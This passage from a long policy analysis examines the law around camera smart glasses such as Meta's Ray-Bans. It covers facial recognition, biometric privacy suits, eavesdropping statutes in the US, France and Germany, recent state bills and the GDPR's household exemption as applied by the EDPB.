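Andy Stone, Meta's communications chief, first said that Meta could not explain how the feature would work because it "doesn't exist". Four days after the report, he called it "purely exploratory" and said Meta had made no final decision, according to Ars Technica's *One day after discovery, Meta pulls facial recognition code* (2026). Meta also said it was not building a central database of faces. It did not explain why it had removed the code.

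On a podcast in July, Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, said the glasses would recognise "somebody you met in person with your glasses on who introduced themselves", or someone the wearer had told them to remember. *Meta CTO confirms facial recognition in AI glasses* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported that Meta was exploring several uses for the feature, including help for visually impaired people.

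Bosworth's version is much narrower than the one in February, which might have included strangers with public Instagram accounts. Meta may have dropped that option, or Bosworth may have described only the part that is easiest to defend. The code doesn't show which. WIRED found that Meta's servers could supply the set of faces on each phone, and Meta would not say whether it had already created any profiles for that purpose. A company could keep its promise not to build a central database and still send a list of faces to each of millions of phones.

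Meta retreated from NameTag much faster than it had after the reports from Nairobi, when it replaced the contractor but kept human review. It lost little by removing the code, since no customer was using it. Meta also knew that faceprints could be expensive, having paid about $2 billion to settle claims in Illinois and Texas over the old Facebook system.

### Who can sue over a faceprint

The most important of these laws is the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008. Before a company collects a scan of someone's face geometry, it must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and get a written release. People whose rights a company has violated can sue it themselves, for $1,000 if the company was negligent and $5,000 if it acted intentionally or recklessly. In 2019 the state's supreme court ruled that they don't have to prove any other harm. Facebook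 later settled a class action under the law for $650 million. In Texas, which has a similar law, only the attorney general can sue.

The Illinois law protects bystanders better than Meta's promises to its customers do, because it covers people who have bought nothing. In *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024), a man without a Facebook account sued over photographs that his friends had uploaded. A federal appeals court accepted that the law protects people who don't use the service, but he lost because the numbers Facebook had computed from his face could not identify him. That ruling might help the maker of glasses that delete a stranger's faceprint at once, but it would probably be less help to the maker of an app that stores her face to process later.

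Companies also argue that they do not possess faceprints that stay on a customer's phone. Judges have ruled both ways on this, according to WIRED. An Illinois appeals court ruled for Apple in 2022 over Face ID, which unlocks a phone, and a federal judge dismissed a suit over Samsung's photo app in 2024. But another federal judge let a case over Apple's photo app go ahead in 2021, and it became a class action in June 2026. Much depends on whether the feature is optional and whether the company can access the data. If Meta can add faces to the phone from its servers, it will find it harder to claim that the faceprints on it belong to the customer alone.

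The Illinois law covers individuals as well as companies, so a bystander could in principle sue the wearer, but would first have to identify them. Other states may follow Illinois in letting people sue. The Next Web's *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app* reported that the Massachusetts House of Representatives had unanimously passed a consumer privacy bill that would let people sue, around the time of WIRED's first report or shortly after.

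### What the EU's AI Act leaves open

The EU's AI Act of 2024 bans some kinds of face recognition, including building or expanding a face recognition database by indiscriminately scraping pictures from the internet or security cameras. That ban applies to the makers of face search services like the one in the Harvard demonstration, no matter who uses them. It doesn't clearly cover a database that a wearer builds from the faces of people he meets.

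The act's best-known ban covers real-time identification at a distance in public places only when it is for law enforcement, and even then there are exceptions. It does not cover a man identifying passengers on a train for his own amusement.

Systems that identify people at a distance without their active involvement can also count as high-risk, which brings duties on testing, documentation and human oversight that the EU is phasing in. Under one of these rules, nobody should act on an identification until at least two people have confirmed it. That makes sense in a police control room, but not for someone at a party whose glasses supply a guest's name. Meta would therefore have strong reasons to argue that its feature isn't this kind of system.

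Most of these duties apply to the manufacturer. The act exempts people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional activities from its duties for users, so it places few obligations on a private wearer. The exemption does not cover a security guard who wears the same glasses at work. Data protection law puts separate limits on faceprints.

### Cameras at the front door

Face recognition is already in ordinary use on doorsteps. Google's Nest cameras have offered it for years, and Ring introduced its version, Familiar Faces, in the United States in December 2025. A Ring owner who turns it on can name up to 50 people and then get alerts that identify them by name instead of as "a person".

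Naming visitors at a door is much easier than naming people in the street. If 20 people come to the door in a day, the software makes at most 1,000 comparisons. At one false match per million comparisons, it would misname a visitor about once every two years and nine months. The owner also already knows most visitors, so he learns little from the camera that he could not see by looking out.

Delivery workers have more to complain about. Suppose a postwoman calls at 400 houses a day and one in 20 has such a camera. Twenty cameras would analyse her face every working day, and she couldn't avoid them without refusing to deliver the post. Ring says that after 30 days it deletes faces the owner has not named, but the cameras would analyse hers again on her next round.

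The law has limited where companies offer face recognition. Ring does not offer Familiar Faces in Illinois, Texas or Portland, Oregon, and Google does not offer its version on Nest cameras in Illinois. The companies evidently decided that getting a written release from every visitor was impractical. If Meta reaches the same conclusion about people in the street, its glasses might stop recognising a wearer's friends when she enters Illinois.

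### The case for recognising faces

A sighted woman who enters a room can see a colleague and walk over, but a blind woman has to wait until the colleague speaks. Mike Buckley, who runs Be My Eyes, a company that makes technology for blind people, told the New York Times that he had discussed face-recognising glasses with Meta for a year. He called them "so important and powerful for this group of humans". The president of the National Federation of the Blind said he would support offering the glasses at its conference.

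People with prosopagnosia, who see normally but have great difficulty recognising faces, could benefit in the same way. By common estimates, about one person in 50 has it to some degree. Some fail to recognise close relatives in unexpected places, and other people think them rude.

In Nissenbaum's terms, this use changes little. People expect their colleagues to recognise them, and the glasses would give a blind colleague information everyone else in the room already has. The 75 organisations did not discuss blind people in their letter. Their strongest examples, the stalker on the subway and the protester outside a clinic, involve strangers, whom a blind person's sighted friends would not recognise either.

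A feature limited to people the wearer has already met would avoid many of these cases, but it could still help a violent man find a partner who had fled him. He would recognise her himself if he saw her, but glasses that scan a whole crowd might pick her out when he hadn't noticed her. They would be more dangerous still if they also recorded where they had detected her, as always-on glasses could. The New York Times reported that face recognition would be a key feature of Meta's "super sensing" glasses, which might remind a wearer of a task when a colleague came into view.

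Telling someone your name is also different from agreeing to let them store your faceprint. A stricter design would ask each contact for approval on their own phone and let them withdraw it at any time. The glasses would delete every other faceprint immediately. This would answer the senators' question about how Meta would check consent, at least for contacts who approved. With 200 contacts and the illustrative error rate above, a blind wearer who passed 500 strangers a day would hear a wrong name about once every ten days.

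The glasses would still scan strangers for a moment, and some people object even to that. A contact's phone could instead send its owner's name to the blind person's phone when the two were close, without using a camera. This would work only for contacts who had installed the software and had their phones with them. It would also tell the blind woman that her colleague was nearby, but not which of the people in front of her he was.

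## Laws against secret recording, and bills aimed at camera glasses

Only a few American states have laws on faceprints. In the other states, a woman who finds that a stranger's glasses have recorded her depends on older laws against eavesdropping. These protect what people say far better than they protect their appearance. Legislators also wrote them with recordings and human listeners in mind, and an AI assistant may involve neither.

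### The uninvited ear

American law's distinction between sound and images owes much to *Katz v. United States* (1967). FBI agents had attached a microphone to the outside of a Los Angeles telephone booth and recorded a gambler's side of his calls. The government argued that he could hardly expect privacy in a booth made partly of glass. The Supreme Court answered that he had gone inside to keep out "the uninvited ear", not "the intruding eye", and that the agents had needed a warrant.

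In 1968 Congress extended the idea to private citizens. Federal law forbids anyone to pick up a conversation with a device if the speakers are justified in expecting that nobody is doing so. The law makes an exception when one person in the conversation consents, and that person can be the one recording. A guest may therefore secretly record her host, unless she does it to commit a crime or a civil wrong. States can be stricter, and about a dozen, including California and Pennsylvania, require all-party consent, meaning everyone in a private conversation must agree.

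No comparable federal law covers images. American judges usually hold that people cannot expect privacy in what they show to passers-by, so filming in the street is mostly legal. State laws make some exceptions. In California, for example, it is a crime to use a concealed camera to film an identifiable person undressing in a changing room, if the aim is to invade that person's privacy. A Californian appeal court decided in 2000 that the state's all-party rule does not apply to video without sound, according to RCFP's *Hidden cameras*, a guide from a press freedom organisation.

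Julie Salley criticised this reasoning in *SB 1130* (2026), her analysis for the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Like Nissenbaum, she rejects the idea that people give up their privacy wherever strangers can see them. Following the law professor Daniel Solove, she argues that people in public rely on obscurity rather than secrecy.

### One café table, two laws

Suppose Anna is back in the café, telling her friend about her antidepressants and Paul's drinking while someone's assistant records the sound. Whether the recording is legal depends on who is wearing the assistant and how far her voice carries.

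| Who records | Federal law | California law |
|---|---|---|
| The friend, with nobody else in earshot | Lawful, because the friend is part of the conversation | A crime unless Anna agreed |
| The friend, with other customers close by | Lawful | Probably lawful, because Anna could expect others to overhear |
| The man at the next table, who can hear Anna anyway | Probably lawful, because she spoke within his hearing | Probably lawful for the same reason |
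| The man at the next table, whose microphones pick up a whisper he could not hear | Probably a crime | Probably a crime |

These outcomes are only probable because judges decide such cases on details like how loudly people spoke and how close the others were. Paul has no say in any of the four cases because only the people in a conversation can give or refuse consent to recording it.

California's recording law, though known as strict, is of little use to Anna if she spoke loudly enough to be overheard. It requires everyone's consent only for confidential conversations, which exclude any that the speakers may reasonably expect someone to overhear or record. As more people wear recording glasses, it becomes easier to argue that everyone in a café should expect to be recorded, so the spread of the glasses weakens the law's protection against them. Someone whose conversation does qualify can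 sue for $5,000 per violation or three times the damage, whichever is greater.

### Private words in France and Germany

Secretly recording your own conversations can be a crime in France. Article 226-1 of the Penal Code punishes anyone who deliberately intrudes on another person's private life by capturing, recording or transmitting words spoken privately or confidentially, without the speaker's consent. The maximum penalty is normally a year in prison and a fine of €45,000. The article protects such speech anywhere, but it covers pictures only if the person is in a private place, such as a home. Anna's friend would therefore risk prosecution for secretly recording her in the café, while a stranger who filmed her there without sound generally would not.

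French courts presume that people consented to a recording if it was made in full view of them and they could have objected but did not. This rule works for a tape recorder on a table. With glasses that look ordinary, the presumption depends on whether the speaker realised the glasses were recording, and often the only clue is a small light.

Section 201 of the German Criminal Code carries up to three years in prison for recording someone's non-public speech without authority, even if the person recording takes part in the conversation. Giving such a recording to someone else is also an offence, so a wearer whose glasses send the sound to a company might commit both offences. German courts have disagreed about whether the law covers speech that strangers can overhear, notably when people filmed police officers in the street with sound. Section 201a, which covers pictures, mainly protects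 people in their homes and in places screened from view, such as toilets.

### A doll called Cayla

Germany also bans certain devices whether or not anyone has misused them. In February 2017 the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal agency that regulates telecommunications, banned My Friend Cayla, a doll that answered children's questions through a microphone, a Bluetooth link and a phone app. Anyone within range could connect a phone to the doll without a password and listen to the room. The agency did not need evidence that anyone had eavesdropped on a child, because a transmitter disguised as a toy was itself illegal. It told parents to make the dolls unusable.

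Section 8 of the TDDDG, Germany's data protection act for telecommunications and digital services, now contains a ban on devices that pass for everyday objects and are intended for filming others unnoticed (Knake, 2026, *Meta's AI Modes Record Without the LED. Should Germany's Regulator Reconsider?*). A device counts as intended for this if the people affected cannot clearly recognise its recording function during normal use.

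HateAid, a German human rights organisation, believes this describes Meta's glasses. On 12 August 2026 it filed a criminal complaint against Meta, Ray-Ban, Oakley and four retailers with the Frankfurt prosecutors who specialise in internet crime. In *Big Brother is watching*, HateAid argues that selling the glasses in Germany is a crime and calls for a sales ban on the second-generation Ray-Ban Meta Wayfarer. It also wants binding design rules, such as coloured markings on the cameras.

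The Bundesnetzagentur, which could ban the glasses without going to court, disagreed. A spokesperson told the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung in mid-August that the Ray-Ban Meta models examined so far did not meet the conditions for a ban. The agency considers whether a bystander can tell that a recording is under way, and it regards the light on the frame as a sufficient signal. It had not opened formal proceedings.

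That assessment doesn't cover the AI functions, during which Meta keeps the light off. When Knake asked about them, the agency replied that it could not currently assess them and had not physically inspected the Wayfarer model in HateAid's complaint. The light may be enough if a picture taken for the assistant doesn't count as a recording. If it does count, a person in front of the glasses can't recognise the recording in normal use, which is close to the definition in Section 8.

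A second organisation, the federation of German consumer organisations, has since opposed the glasses. On 24 November its head, Ramona Pop, announced legal action against Meta and the makers of Ray-Ban over data privacy, according to Geo News' *Meta, Ray-Ban face lawsuit in Germany over smart glasses* (2026). The federation's earlier suit over Sentry Mode led Tesla to warn its buyers, so a civil case may bring changes sooner than the criminal complaint.

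### Bills in California, Pennsylvania and Louisiana

At least ten American states considered bills on smart glasses in 2026, mostly to keep them out of schools, and Utah enacted one of these, according to LexisNexis' *Privacy concerns about smart glasses catch legislators’ eyes*. Legislators in California, Pennsylvania and Louisiana went beyond schools:

| | California, SB 1130 | Pennsylvania, HB 2603 | Louisiana, Act 965 |
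|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Vetoed in September 2026 | Still before legislators in October 2026 | In force since 1 August 2026 |
| Devices | Almost anything worn that can record or send data | Almost anything worn that can record or send data | Glasses only |
| Maker's duty | A noticeable light, sound or other indicator from 2028 | A visible indicator | None |
| Wearer's duty | Get explicit consent in parts of a business where people reasonably expect privacy | Get explicit consent wherever people reasonably expect privacy | Tell everyone in the conversation |
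| Consequences | Up to a year in jail and a $1,500 fine for wearers, up to $2,500 per violation for sellers | $500 to $1,500 per device for makers | Damages and legal costs |

The Californian bill, by Senator Eloise Gómez Reyes, became milder in the legislature. An earlier version, which a California Senate committee analysed, would have let prosecutors treat forbidden recording as a felony. The final version made both forbidden recording and disabling the indicator misdemeanours. In July the exemption for disabled people covered hearing aids and communication devices. By September, according to the summary in CalMatters' *SB 1130* (2026), legislators had extended it to devices that help someone with a disability take part in daily life, which would include a blind wearer's camera. They also limited the penalties for makers and sellers to knowing violations.

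Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, LAist reported on 1 October in *Newsom vetoes measure that would have penalized the use of smart glasses* (2026). In his message to legislators, quoted in Sataua's *Newsom agrees smart glasses need privacy rules* (2026), he accepted that invasive uses of the glasses "demand a legislative response". But he thought the bill could cover smartwatches and other everyday devices and cause "significant confusion and unintended consequences", and he pointed out that California already punishes people who record confidential conversations or film others in private places.

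He was right about the definition, at least as it stood in July. It covered any device worn on the body that could send data it received to another device. Taken literally, that includes a chest strap that sends a runner's heart rate to her phone. Limiting the definition to devices with a camera or microphone would have excluded the strap but not the smartwatches. Newsom's office would not tell Sataua whether he would sign a narrower bill. California legislators can override a veto but almost never do.

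Pennsylvania's bill, which Representative Joe Ciresi introduced in June, places most of the burden on makers. BGR's *New Law Would Require A Recording Light On All Smart Glasses* reports a $500 fine per device for a maker's first violation, so a company that sold 10,000 pairs without a light would owe $5 million. Retailers would first receive a written warning. They would also have to give each buyer a separate, conspicuous notice of the recording rules, according to SlashGear's *New Proposed Law Aims To Put A Recording Light* (2026). A clause quoted in Gizmodo's *Smart Glasses Would Legally Require a Recording Light Under Proposed Law* would bar anyone wearing a device without a working light from recording another person anywhere, even on the street, without that person's actual knowledge.

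In October a Pennsylvania House committee advanced a bill that requires visible indicators. An added provision on faceprints prohibits devices from using a stranger's biometric data to identify them. The bill had to pass both chambers before the session ended on 30 November, or it would lapse. Gonzalez (2026) reported in *As Pennsylvania’s Legislature Wraps Up Its Session* that legislators were likely to pass fewer individual bills than in any session since at least 1973.

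Louisiana's law came from complaints about men who use camera glasses to film themselves approaching women. Louisiana Illuminator's *Rise of ‘manfluencers’ leads Louisiana to propose update* (2026) explains that Representative Laurie Schlegel first proposed requiring everyone's consent to record in-person conversations. Legislators reduced this to a duty to notify. Under Louisiana Legislature's *Act No. 965* (2026), someone in a direct conversation may not use glasses to "video and record or transcribe" it unless all participants have been specifically told about it.

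The act would help Anna against her friend but not against the man at the next table, because it exempts anyone who is not part of the conversation. It also exempts background capture in public places, recordings that a participant makes in his own home, and recordings meant as evidence. The act applies only to eyewear, so it would not cover a pendant that records all day. It has no exemption for disability, so a deaf man whose glasses caption his companion's speech appears to need to tell her first, a small burden that would recur in every conversation.

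A woman who sues under the act has to show actual damage. The text requires damage from "intentional unlawful videoing and recording and dissemination", but the summary in the Louisiana Legislature's *Résumé Digest* (2026) has "recording or dissemination". If judges follow the text, a man who secretly films a woman and never shows anyone the video may owe her nothing, as would have been the case under the right to privacy that Warren and Brandeis proposed in 1890.

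Recording laws vary by state in Australia, as they do in America. In New South Wales everyone in a private conversation must generally agree to a recording, while in Victoria someone taking part may record it secretly. Since June 2025 Australians have also been able to sue over serious invasions of privacy, including watching, listening to or recording a person's private activities. The federal government's 2026 proposals on camera glasses cover only its own workplaces and public service offices.

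### Is existing law enough?

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, opposes new laws aimed at the glasses themselves. Its report *How Existing Laws Can Address Surveillance Fears About Smart Glasses* (Ambrose, 2026) argues that every state already has laws on recording conversations and that a phone could livestream all day without a warning light. People once made the same complaints about cameras, and later about camera phones. Ambrose does favour action against accessories that defeat the recording light, similar to existing bans on signal jammers and on licence plate covers that stop toll cameras from reading the plate.

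The trade association TechNet and its allies opposed California's SB 1130, but they told the committee that they did not object to liability for people who knowingly make, sell or use tampering tools. Newsom could therefore have had a bill against tampering that faced little opposition. The groups disputed the mandatory indicators, the consent rule and who should be liable for a misused device. TechNet wanted the wearer to be liable, and feared that a prosecutor might argue that a manufacturer "operates" glasses whose recordings it transmits and stores.

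Existing law does not cover the most common complaint very well. Suppose a man wearing camera glasses secretly films himself flirting with a woman on a beach and posts the video. Under federal law and in most states, his own consent is enough because he is part of the conversation. In California he would need her consent only if the conversation was confidential, which is doubtful on a crowded beach. Laws everywhere mostly allow him to record the images. She might have a claim over the posting, particularly if he made money from it, but secretly filming her was probably legal. SB 1130's consent rule would not have changed that, because a beach is not a place of business, but Louisiana's act does apply to him.

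Supporters of the bills also argue that victims can seldom detect or prove a secret recording. Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, told the Californian committee about a woman who realised during a Brazilian wax that the technician was wearing Meta glasses. The technician assured her that they were not recording, but she had no way to check. Existing Californian law might not have helped her even if the glasses had been recording, because the rule about changing rooms and similar places applies to a "concealed" camera, and Consumer Reports doubted whether glasses worn in plain view count as one.

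Low odds of detection also weaken the deterrent. If one victim in 500 finds out, identifies the wearer and wins $5,000, the average penalty is $10 per secret recording. A rule requiring manufacturers to include a light is easier to enforce, because an inspector can buy a pair and check. But it would do nothing about pairs whose owners have drilled out the light, and many bystanders would still overlook a working light.

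The opponents' strongest argument is that the bill was vague. TechNet described a patient who films a card game in a doctor's waiting room and catches another patient in the background, and a commuter who records his trip past a gym that is weighing customers on the pavement outside. Neither man could be sure whether he was committing a crime. But California's law against filming people undressing already refers to places where someone has "a reasonable expectation of privacy", and judges have been able to apply those words. The bill's main change was to drop the requirement that the person filmed be undressed. Legislators could have removed most of the doubt by listing the rooms they had in mind, such as changing rooms and examination rooms.

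### When the assistant stores nothing

All of these cases assume that somebody ends up with a recording. An assistant can instead turn speech into captions that vanish, or listen for a few facts and delete the sound. Judges have hardly begun to decide whether that breaks laws on secret recording, although suits over AI note-takers have started to raise related questions. The wording differs a good deal from law to law:

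| Law | What it forbids without consent | Speech analysed live, with no sound kept |
|---|---|---|
| US federal law | Acquiring the contents of a conversation with a device | Possibly covered, since nothing has to be stored |
| California's all-party rule | Using an amplifying or recording device to eavesdrop or record | Possibly covered as eavesdropping |
| Louisiana's Act 965 | Using glasses to video and record or transcribe | Perhaps covered if the result is a transcript |
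| France, Article 226-1 | Capturing, recording or transmitting private words | Probably covered |
| Germany, Section 201 | Recording speech, or overhearing it with a listening device | Unclear in both respects |

The older laws cover more than recording because legislators wanted to stop people from listening in on tapped lines. With an assistant, no person may ever hear the words, so a judge would have to decide whether software can eavesdrop, and on whose behalf. Federal judges in California have split over a similar question about companies that run chat windows on other firms' websites. Some treat such a company as a tool of the website's owner, who is part of the conversation. Others treat it as an outside listener if it is able to use the contents for its own purposes. Under the second view, Anna's friend might be allowed to hear her, but the company behind the friend's glasses might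 not.

It is unclear even how long software must hold sound before it counts as "recording". Software has to hold sound briefly to analyse it, and speech recognition systems often work on stretches of up to 30 seconds. If that temporary copy counts, nearly every voice assistant records. Otherwise, a maker could transcribe a whole day, delete the sound as it went, and claim never to have recorded anyone. This narrower definition would benefit Meta's "super sensing" proposal, in which the company would keep extracted information but no raw footage.

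Louisiana's legislators are unusual in naming transcription, but their wording is ambiguous. "Video and record or transcribe" could cover any transcript made with glasses, or only one made while the camera is filming. The word "transcribe" may also not cover the entry that might hurt Anna most, because an assistant that discarded her sentences and saved only "Anna takes antidepressants" would arguably not have transcribed anything.

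Recording also becomes harder to prove. A posted video shows that somebody filmed, but a one-line note in a stranger's account shows at most that he knows something, which he could have overheard without a device.

Legislators who want to cover assistants that process what they see and hear without recording it face the problem that sank SB 1130. A law that covers only devices that record would miss these assistants, but one that covers any device that sends data would also apply to heart-rate straps. Public Citizen, an American consumer group, has written a model law that restricts processing rather than recording. It would bar companies from supplying wearable devices that use biometric data to identify anyone other than the user. This would stop camera glasses from recognising a bystander's face, but not from noting what the bystander said.

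## Data protection law: who answers for a recording of a stranger

Laws against secret recording deal mainly with the person who records. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, applies instead to the controller, whoever decides why and how to process personal data. That can be the wearer, the maker of the glasses or the company behind the AI assistant. Personal data include any information about an identifiable person, so the GDPR covers written notes as well as pictures and sound. The note "Anna takes antidepressants" would be personal data even if the neighbour's assistant kept no sound.

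A controller needs one of six legal grounds for using personal data, such as consent, and must tell people what it is doing with it. People can ask for a copy of their data or demand that the controller erase it. Regulators can fine a company up to €20 million or 4 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The GDPR has an exemption for private life because these duties would be unreasonable for someone who has filmed a birthday party.

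### The household exemption

The GDPR does not apply to what people do as part of "a purely personal or household activity". Without this exemption, anyone who kept an address book would owe a privacy notice to everyone in it. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, has interpreted the exemption narrowly since its 2003 ruling on Bodil Lindqvist, a volunteer in a Swedish parish. She had written about her fellow volunteers on a web page and mentioned that one had injured her foot. The court held that publishing on the internet to an unlimited number of people is not a household activity.

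Vandals had repeatedly broken the windows of František Ryneš's family home in the Czech Republic, so he fixed a camera under the eaves. It filmed his entrance, the public footpath and the door of the house opposite, without sound, and recorded over old footage when the disk was full. In October 2007 a shot from a catapult broke another window, and his footage helped the police identify two suspects. One of them questioned whether the filming was legal. Although Ryneš had not published the footage, the Czech data protection authority found that he had broken the law because he had filmed people in the street without their consent and had not told them.

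In *Ryneš* (2014), the Court of Justice agreed that the exemption did not cover him, so data protection law applied. The judges reasoned that exceptions to a fundamental right may go only as far as strictly necessary, and that filming even part of a public space is not a "purely" personal activity, since the camera points outwards from its owner's private sphere. This did not in itself make the camera illegal, because the law allowed the authorities to take account of his interest in protecting his family and property.

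The law firm Noerr has a reasonable case for doubting whether this ruling suits cameras people carry. Ryneš's camera watched the same few metres day and night, so it could record every time his neighbour left the house. Someone who films a street market through glasses records each passer-by for a second or two. If filming any public space were enough to lose the exemption, every tourist filming with a phone would have to give strangers a privacy notice. The 2020 guidelines on video devices from the EDPB, the joint board of the EU's regulators, exempt a tourist who films his holiday as long as he shows the video only to friends and family. Noerr also points out that regulators can relax strict views. Hamburg's data protection authority has ended the automatic blurring of buildings on Google Street View, which German regulators had considered legally necessary 15 years earlier.

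This case weakens as the filming becomes more frequent. Glasses that record all day would capture the neighbour's door every time their owner walked past it, and his colleagues for eight hours at a stretch. According to the compendium on smart glasses that the CNIL published for the G7 regulators, Japanese courts tend to dismiss complaints about fixed surveillance cameras unless the owner installed them to track a particular person. The regulators consider glasses more worrying than fixed cameras because, with AI, face recognition and location data, a wearer could follow someone from place to place.

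### What Statement 1/2026 asks of wearers and companies

On 13 October 2026 the EDPB applied these rulings to camera glasses in its Statement 1/2026. The EDPB described the statement's 36 paragraphs as preliminary reflections, but they are fairly definite about who must do what.

A wearer who shares a photo or video only with a family member or friend is exempt from data protection law, as is one who uses the glasses for personal translation in a private setting. The exemption ends when the wearer posts to a public account or uses the glasses for official, professional or political purposes. The wearer is then a controller, alone or jointly with a company, and must inform the people filmed. Even an exempt wearer may break other laws, such as the German and French rules on private speech.

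The EDPB's press release the same day described the exemption differently, as covering someone who "records a video of family members or friends". That wording makes the exemption depend on who is filmed, whereas the statement makes it depend on who receives the recording. The press release is more favourable to a stranger in the background, but the regulators adopted the statement. Neither wording settles whether the exemption covers a wearer who posts to a private account with 800 followers.

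The exemption protects only the wearer. Companies that supply the means for private filming must still comply with the GDPR, and the board says that a maker or AI provider is a controller if it determines the purposes and means of the processing. Its main example is an AI provider that analyses a picture from the glasses to answer the wearer's question when other people are in view. Such a company "should not rely on the users' actions" to meet its own duties towards those people, so it is not enough to tell customers to ask permission, as Meta and Google both do.

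This differs from the outcome for Tesla in 2023, when the Dutch authority held car owners responsible for Sentry Mode recordings. Tesla said that footage stayed in the car, whereas pictures for Meta's assistant go to Meta. Responsibility would be less clear for glasses that analysed everything on the device and sent the maker nothing. The wearer might be exempt, and the maker could argue that it had only sold a product. Privacy advocates generally prefer processing on the device, but here it could leave a bystander with nobody to complain to under the GDPR.

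The board found that current indicators leave many people unaware that someone is processing their data. A privacy notice on a website doesn't help, because the maker has no contact with a stranger on the pavement. According to SmarterArticles, the board wants:

- lights that people can see in many lighting conditions
- sounds, such as a shutter click
- commands that the wearer speaks aloud
- alerts on the phones of people who have signed up for them
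- frames that people can more easily tell apart from ordinary glasses

The indicators should be "impossible or difficult to disable", and the glasses should not record while the indicators are covered. Meta's summer updates were meant to prevent such recording. The request for distinctive frames is harder on manufacturers, since the glasses sold largely because they look like ordinary Ray-Bans. Spoken commands also conflict with how the products are developing, because some models now respond to a wristband that detects small hand movements.

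The board's concern covers processing in general, so it is hard to reconcile with Meta's practice of leaving the light off when the assistant uses the camera.

### Why a company can seldom rely on consent

Consent under the GDPR must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. The board considers this difficult for a maker or AI provider to obtain from bystanders it has no relationship with. Consent given after the recording is not valid, so it doesn't help the company if the wearer asks afterwards. Asking beforehand would help only if the wearer also explained what the company does with the picture, as the bystanders in the Californian lawsuit argue.

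EU rules on electronic communications also require consent before anyone stores or reads information on a connected device. The G7 regulators apply those rules to smart glasses, but the consent must come from the glasses' user, so the rules don't protect the people in front of the camera.

Companies therefore usually turn to "legitimate interests", a ground that does not require permission. They must show that they have a lawful interest, that they need the data for it, and that the rights of the people concerned do not outweigh it. The last test depends partly on what those people could reasonably expect. The board did not rule this ground out, but it considered the balance "particularly difficult to demonstrate" for AI training and for other commercial uses beyond the service the wearer asked for, because bystanders don't expect such uses and may not know about the recording.

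A ruling from Cologne shows how much that knowledge can matter. In May 2025 the higher regional court there refused to stop Meta from training its AI on public posts by adult users of Facebook and Instagram. Meta had told those users about its plans and let them object. A woman in the background of someone's holiday video gets no such notice and has no chance to object.

The board tied its doubts to "the current insufficient transparency", so makers could improve their lights and then argue that training has become lawful. But a light shows only that a camera is on. Someone who notices it still has no reason to expect that her picture will help train a model. The campaign group NOYB argues that using such data for training should require explicit consent, according to Stephenson Harwood's *Eyes wide open*.

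### One stranger, three uses

Suppose Martin, whose glasses photographed Lena's kitchen, films his son learning to ride a bicycle in a park. For ten seconds the recording also shows a woman on a bench with crutches beside her. Martin sends the video to his mother and later posts it on a public account. Then he asks his AI assistant what is happening by the bench, and it describes the woman.

| | Video sent to his mother | Same video on a public account | Picture sent to the AI assistant |
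|---|---|---|---|
| Martin | Exempt | Controller | Probably exempt, though the EDPB gives no such example |
| Companies | Responsible for anything they do with the video for their own purposes | Same | The AI provider is a controller |
| Main legal problem | None for Martin under the GDPR | He needs a legal ground and must inform the woman | The provider needs a legal ground and has no way to inform her |
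| What the woman can do | Use other laws, such as the French right to one's image | Ask Martin to remove it, or complain to a regulator | Ask the provider to erase it, if she ever finds out |

The first outcome depends on how the board reads the exemption. A judge who applied *Ryneš* literally could object that Martin's camera also pointed at a public park.

In the second case the video is the same, but Martin now has legal duties towards the woman. The CNIL would want him to get her consent before posting. If he had meant to post the video all along, the filming itself was probably not exempt either. There are exceptions for journalism, but a video of a boy on a bicycle would be unlikely to qualify. In 2019 the Court of Justice ruled that a Latvian man who had posted a video of police officers on YouTube could count as a journalist if his sole aim was to inform people.

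The third case did not arise with older cameras. Martin asked for a description of the scene, so the board's strongest doubts do not apply to providing one. They would apply if the provider kept the picture for training, which is a new purpose. The woman's crutches add another difficulty because they may reveal something about her health. The GDPR protects health data more strictly, and a legitimate interest alone is not enough to justify using such data.

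The woman's right to erasure may be of little use. Even if she learned of the picture, the provider could reply that it cannot tell which pictures show her, and the GDPR does not oblige it to collect more information just to find out. She could send a photograph of herself, but the provider would need to run face recognition on other people's pictures to find a match.

### Filming in case of a quarrel

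Along with the statement, the EDPB published *The connected gaze*, a sociological study it had commissioned from Yann Bruna at the CNIL's suggestion. Between March and August 2026, Bruna interviewed 7 people who used camera glasses and 15 who did not. He found the users mainly through social media groups about the glasses. He found the others through chains of acquaintances, to include rural people and people with less education and cultural confidence. For nearly all the interviewees, smart glasses meant Ray-Ban Metas.

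The users liked filming from their own point of view without taking out a phone. One was annoyed at forgetting to bring the glasses on a beach walk, because the phone seemed a poor substitute. Younger interviewees valued them for making Instagram and TikTok videos, even of routine tasks such as stacking supermarket shelves.

Bruna also found people using the glasses to collect evidence against one another. They filmed because they expected somebody to misbehave and wanted proof, and he describes this as everyday life becoming like a court case. Non-users felt the attraction of the glasses too. He found them torn between resistance and regret, and he captures the regret in the phrase "If I had those…".

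Someone who dislikes being filmed by a stranger's glasses may still wish she had worn a pair on the day a neighbour threatened her. Korean drivers resolved the same conflict between privacy and evidence by buying dashcams. But a dashcam is already running when a crash happens, while someone wearing camera glasses chooses when to start filming a quarrel and may leave out how it began.

People who film for evidence are also in a weaker legal position than the tourist. Ryneš was collecting proof against strangers, and the Court of Justice decided that his filming was not a purely household activity. A wearer who records her commute every day in case someone harasses her would probably be a controller and would have to argue that her safety outweighs the interests of everyone else on the train. Whether a court may admit the recording as evidence is a separate question, as the German dashcam ruling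 showed.

Twenty-two interviews cannot show how common any of this is. Most of the seven users also came from enthusiasts' groups, whose members have probably thought more about what the glasses are good for than most buyers.

### How the regulators' tone changed

European regulators had worked out most of this analysis by 2014. That year the EDPB's predecessor, the Article 29 Working Party, warned that the household exemption would generally not cover public posting, and said that companies need a legal ground for any new use of the data. In 2015 the Berlin Group, an international working group of regulators, suggested that very small devices should broadcast a signal instead of relying on a visual cue.

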